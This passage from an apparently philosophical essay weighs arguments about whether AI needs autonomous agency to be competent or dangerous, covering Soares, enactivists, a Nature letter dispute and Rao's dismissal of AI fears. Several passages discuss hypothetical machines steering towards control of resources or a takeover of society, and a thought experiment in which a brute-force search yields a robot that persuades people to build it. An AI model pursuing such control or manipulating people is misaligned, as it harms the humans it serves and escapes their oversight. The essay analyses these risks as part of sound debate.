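Soares never discusses autonomous agency in the enactivist sense. But he expects ordinary training to produce machines that are good at long tasks, and his argument doesn't require them to maintain themselves, so he must deny that competence depends on self-maintenance. Christov-Moore and colleagues, who want to build mortal agents, think that agents working unaided in open-ended settings will probably need to be vulnerable. They also think that people can give machines this vulnerability, so they must reject the claim that software cannot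 be an autonomous agent.

Kiefer worked with Christov-Moore but holds a different position. He agrees with Jaeger that a program on a digital computer has no motivation of its own. But he thinks that states such as knowing and remembering are relatively easy to implement digitally, whereas desires are not. On his view, a digital system could gain a great deal of cognitive power without a matching gain in agency. That makes it hard for him to hold that competence requires autonomous agency, unless he means a kind of competence that knowledge alone cannot provide.

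He regards this as good news for people who worry about AI. Digital systems can easily become more powerful because they can share what they have learned without loss, but sophisticated agency needs hardware that does not allow such copying. It is therefore hard for one system to have both sophisticated agency and this easy growth in power. This is less reassuring for anyone who accepts Soares's argument, because copying a program also copies its behavioural wanting.

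### A dispute in *Nature*

Thompson, the enactivist who thinks that self-production alone cannot ground purposes, seems to agree with Jaeger about software. The Orange Pill Wiki's *Thompson's Nature Letter (2025)* reports that he, Federico Benitez, Cecilia Heyes and Gualtiero Piccinini published a letter in *Nature* in January 2025 called "Why AI will never be able to acquire human-level intelligence". The entry is unsigned and quotes only the letter's title, so it may be wrong about who wrote the letter and what the letter argues.

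According to the entry, the letter names three abilities that language models appear to lack. The first is generalising, which the entry says requires a body that has experienced the world through several senses. The second is building a model of the world that predicts what an action would lead to. The third is selecting relevant information. This is the relevance problem again, and the entry gives the enactivists' answer to it, which is that an organism selects what is relevant through its own sense of what matters.

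A list of abilities that present models lack cannot justify the word "never". The letter must also claim that only a living body could provide those abilities, and according to the entry, it does. The entry also reports that critics called the letter's claims unfalsifiable or circular. The ability to model the world is a poor choice for such a claim, because the theorem of Richens and colleagues, under its assumptions, derives a world-model from success at long tasks without mentioning bodies.

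A year later, in the same journal, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, quotes the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen's summary: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too". Chen and his colleagues argue that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either, and that it need not work the way a human mind does. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, explains that they rely on accumulated evidence because no single test is decisive. They think we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They also answer the objection that language models have no agency.

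One critic of their article objected that it treats people and language models as black boxes and compares only their outputs, even though engineers built the models and know the principles on which they work. That difference is real, but no one can tell which tasks a model will fail at just from knowing that it was trained to predict words, and models that work on the same principle differ enormously in ability.

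Whether Thompson and Chen contradict each other depends on what "selecting relevant information" means. If it means picking out what bears on a task, researchers can test for it, and recent models pass many of the tests. If it means sorting information by one's own needs, no performance could show that a machine does it. In that case, a machine could have all the competence that Chen and colleagues describe without selecting information in the letter's sense.

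### A myth or a danger?

The same ambiguity explains how Jaeger and Soares can write such similar sentences yet have opposite attitudes toward artificial superintelligence. Jaeger calls it "an unrealistic myth" and thinks people should discuss the dangers of today's narrow AI instead. Soares expects superintelligence and fears it. If "agency" meant the same thing in both arguments, at least one of them would have to be wrong about what software can do.

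A single machine could fit both Jaeger's description and Soares's. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks. If a program came to outdo them at nearly every task, including long projects in which it had to keep replanning, he could still say that it had no goals of its own and therefore no true general intelligence. But it would be steering towards outcomes better than people can, which is what Soares fears. Calling superintelligence a myth is therefore reassuring only if the lack of agency would make the machine fail at tasks.

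A book by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith seems to offer two reassurances about AI, one stronger than the other. According to the University at Buffalo's *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, they trace a widespread fear of AI to an error. They think machines can neither become more powerful than humans nor "will" a takeover of society. If machines could never become more powerful than people, there would be much less to fear from them. Their inability to will anything would be far less reassuring, since a machine might steer towards control of resources without willing it in any richer sense.

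### Do fears of AI make sense at all?

Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, goes further than Jaeger and argues that special fears of AI, meaning fears of a superintelligence with intentions of its own, are nonsense, like a fear of ghosts. He accepts ordinary fears, for instance that drones will make killing more efficient or that trading programs will lose billions, and he thinks ordinary engineering can deal with them. He calls words such as "general intelligence", "consciousness" and "intentionality" pseudo-traits. In his view, they may refer to something real in human experience, but people use them so loosely that nobody can say what a "super" version would be.

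Rao complains that people take one narrow measure, such as how many moves ahead a program can think in the board game Go, and extrapolate from it to superintelligence. By that measure, he remarks, a printed bus schedule thinks a thousand moves ahead. He argues that talk of a superhuman mind makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, and if the machine's experience gives it a better grip on reality than people have.

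Rao allows, for the sake of argument, that a computer could have experience. He imagines replacing the neurons of a salamander's brain one at a time with silicon circuits that do the same job, and sees no decisive reason why the result could not have experience. But he denies that there is anything it is like to be GPT-3. An infant can sort its confused sensations into itself and the world because there is a world for them to be about. He considers the text and pictures on the internet a junk heap of records that are not about the world in this way.

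The bus schedule example is a good objection to counting moves, but it does not show that experience is what matters. When a bridge closes, the schedule still lists the same departures, while a navigation device plots another route. Anyone can observe this difference without knowing what it is like to be either of them. Rao finds the "intentionality" of a thermostat simple enough to make sense, and accuses AI-risk theorists of sliding from thermostats to godlike minds. Some probably do, but behavioural wanting is defined the same way for a thermostat as for a much more capable machine. The more capable machine can get round more kinds of obstacle, and the question of whether a machine could become far better than people at this has an answer.

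Someone could also agree with much of Rao's view of experience without sharing his conclusion. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, but treats intelligence as a separate matter. If he is right, a machine could be very good at reaching outcomes without having any experience.

One reader replied to Rao with an example that involves no mind. Suppose a computer used 10^100,000 operations to search through designs for industrial robots by brute force. It would simulate each design's effects on the present world and choose the design whose effects came closest to a target. That design would be extremely good at reaching the target, and at convincing people to build it if necessary. The reader's real-world example was evolution, which has no intelligence or aims but occasionally produces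 a virus that disrupts human civilisation. No actual computer could run the robot search, and the reader thought intelligence mattered for that reason, since it greatly reduces the number of possibilities to examine.

This is a strong reply to Rao, because the danger depends on neither experience nor autonomous agency. It does less to show that a system can be dangerous without behavioural wanting, because choosing a design by its predicted effects is a crude form of consequentialist planning, even if the person who started the search set the target.

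The example shows that Soares's argument and the enactivists' both assume a system that cannot work everything out beforehand. If the simulation were perfect, the robot would never meet a surprise or have to change course, so its design could be as rigid as a row of dominoes. Unlimited computation would therefore remove the need to steer during a long task, just as it would remove the relevance problem. The assumption holds for every machine that anyone will build.

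Rao allows that the fear could become meaningful in one case, that of robots. A robot has a place in the world and a boundary around it, and it could care about its matter and try to protect it. He thinks that an AI of this kind, trained on the structured experience that a body provides, might have experiences that a designer could then try to enhance. His view here is close to that of the enactivists, and the robots he describes resemble the machines that Christov-Moore and colleagues want to study.

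Another reader asked him whether he thought that nobody would ever build such machines, that the machines would certainly not want to crush humanity, or that they would be unable to. The reader disagreed with all three answers, because "never" is a very long time, nobody has worked out how to give machines the right goals, and people might eventually run something like the mathematician John von Neumann's mind at a hundred times its speed and make billions of copies.

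Rao puts the chance of ever building such a machine at about the chance of discovering that ghosts are real. This forecast about what people will build makes sense only if such a machine is a coherent possibility. Given his own account of bodies and boundaries, his charge of nonsense is therefore a disagreement about probabilities, and he gives little evidence for such a low one.
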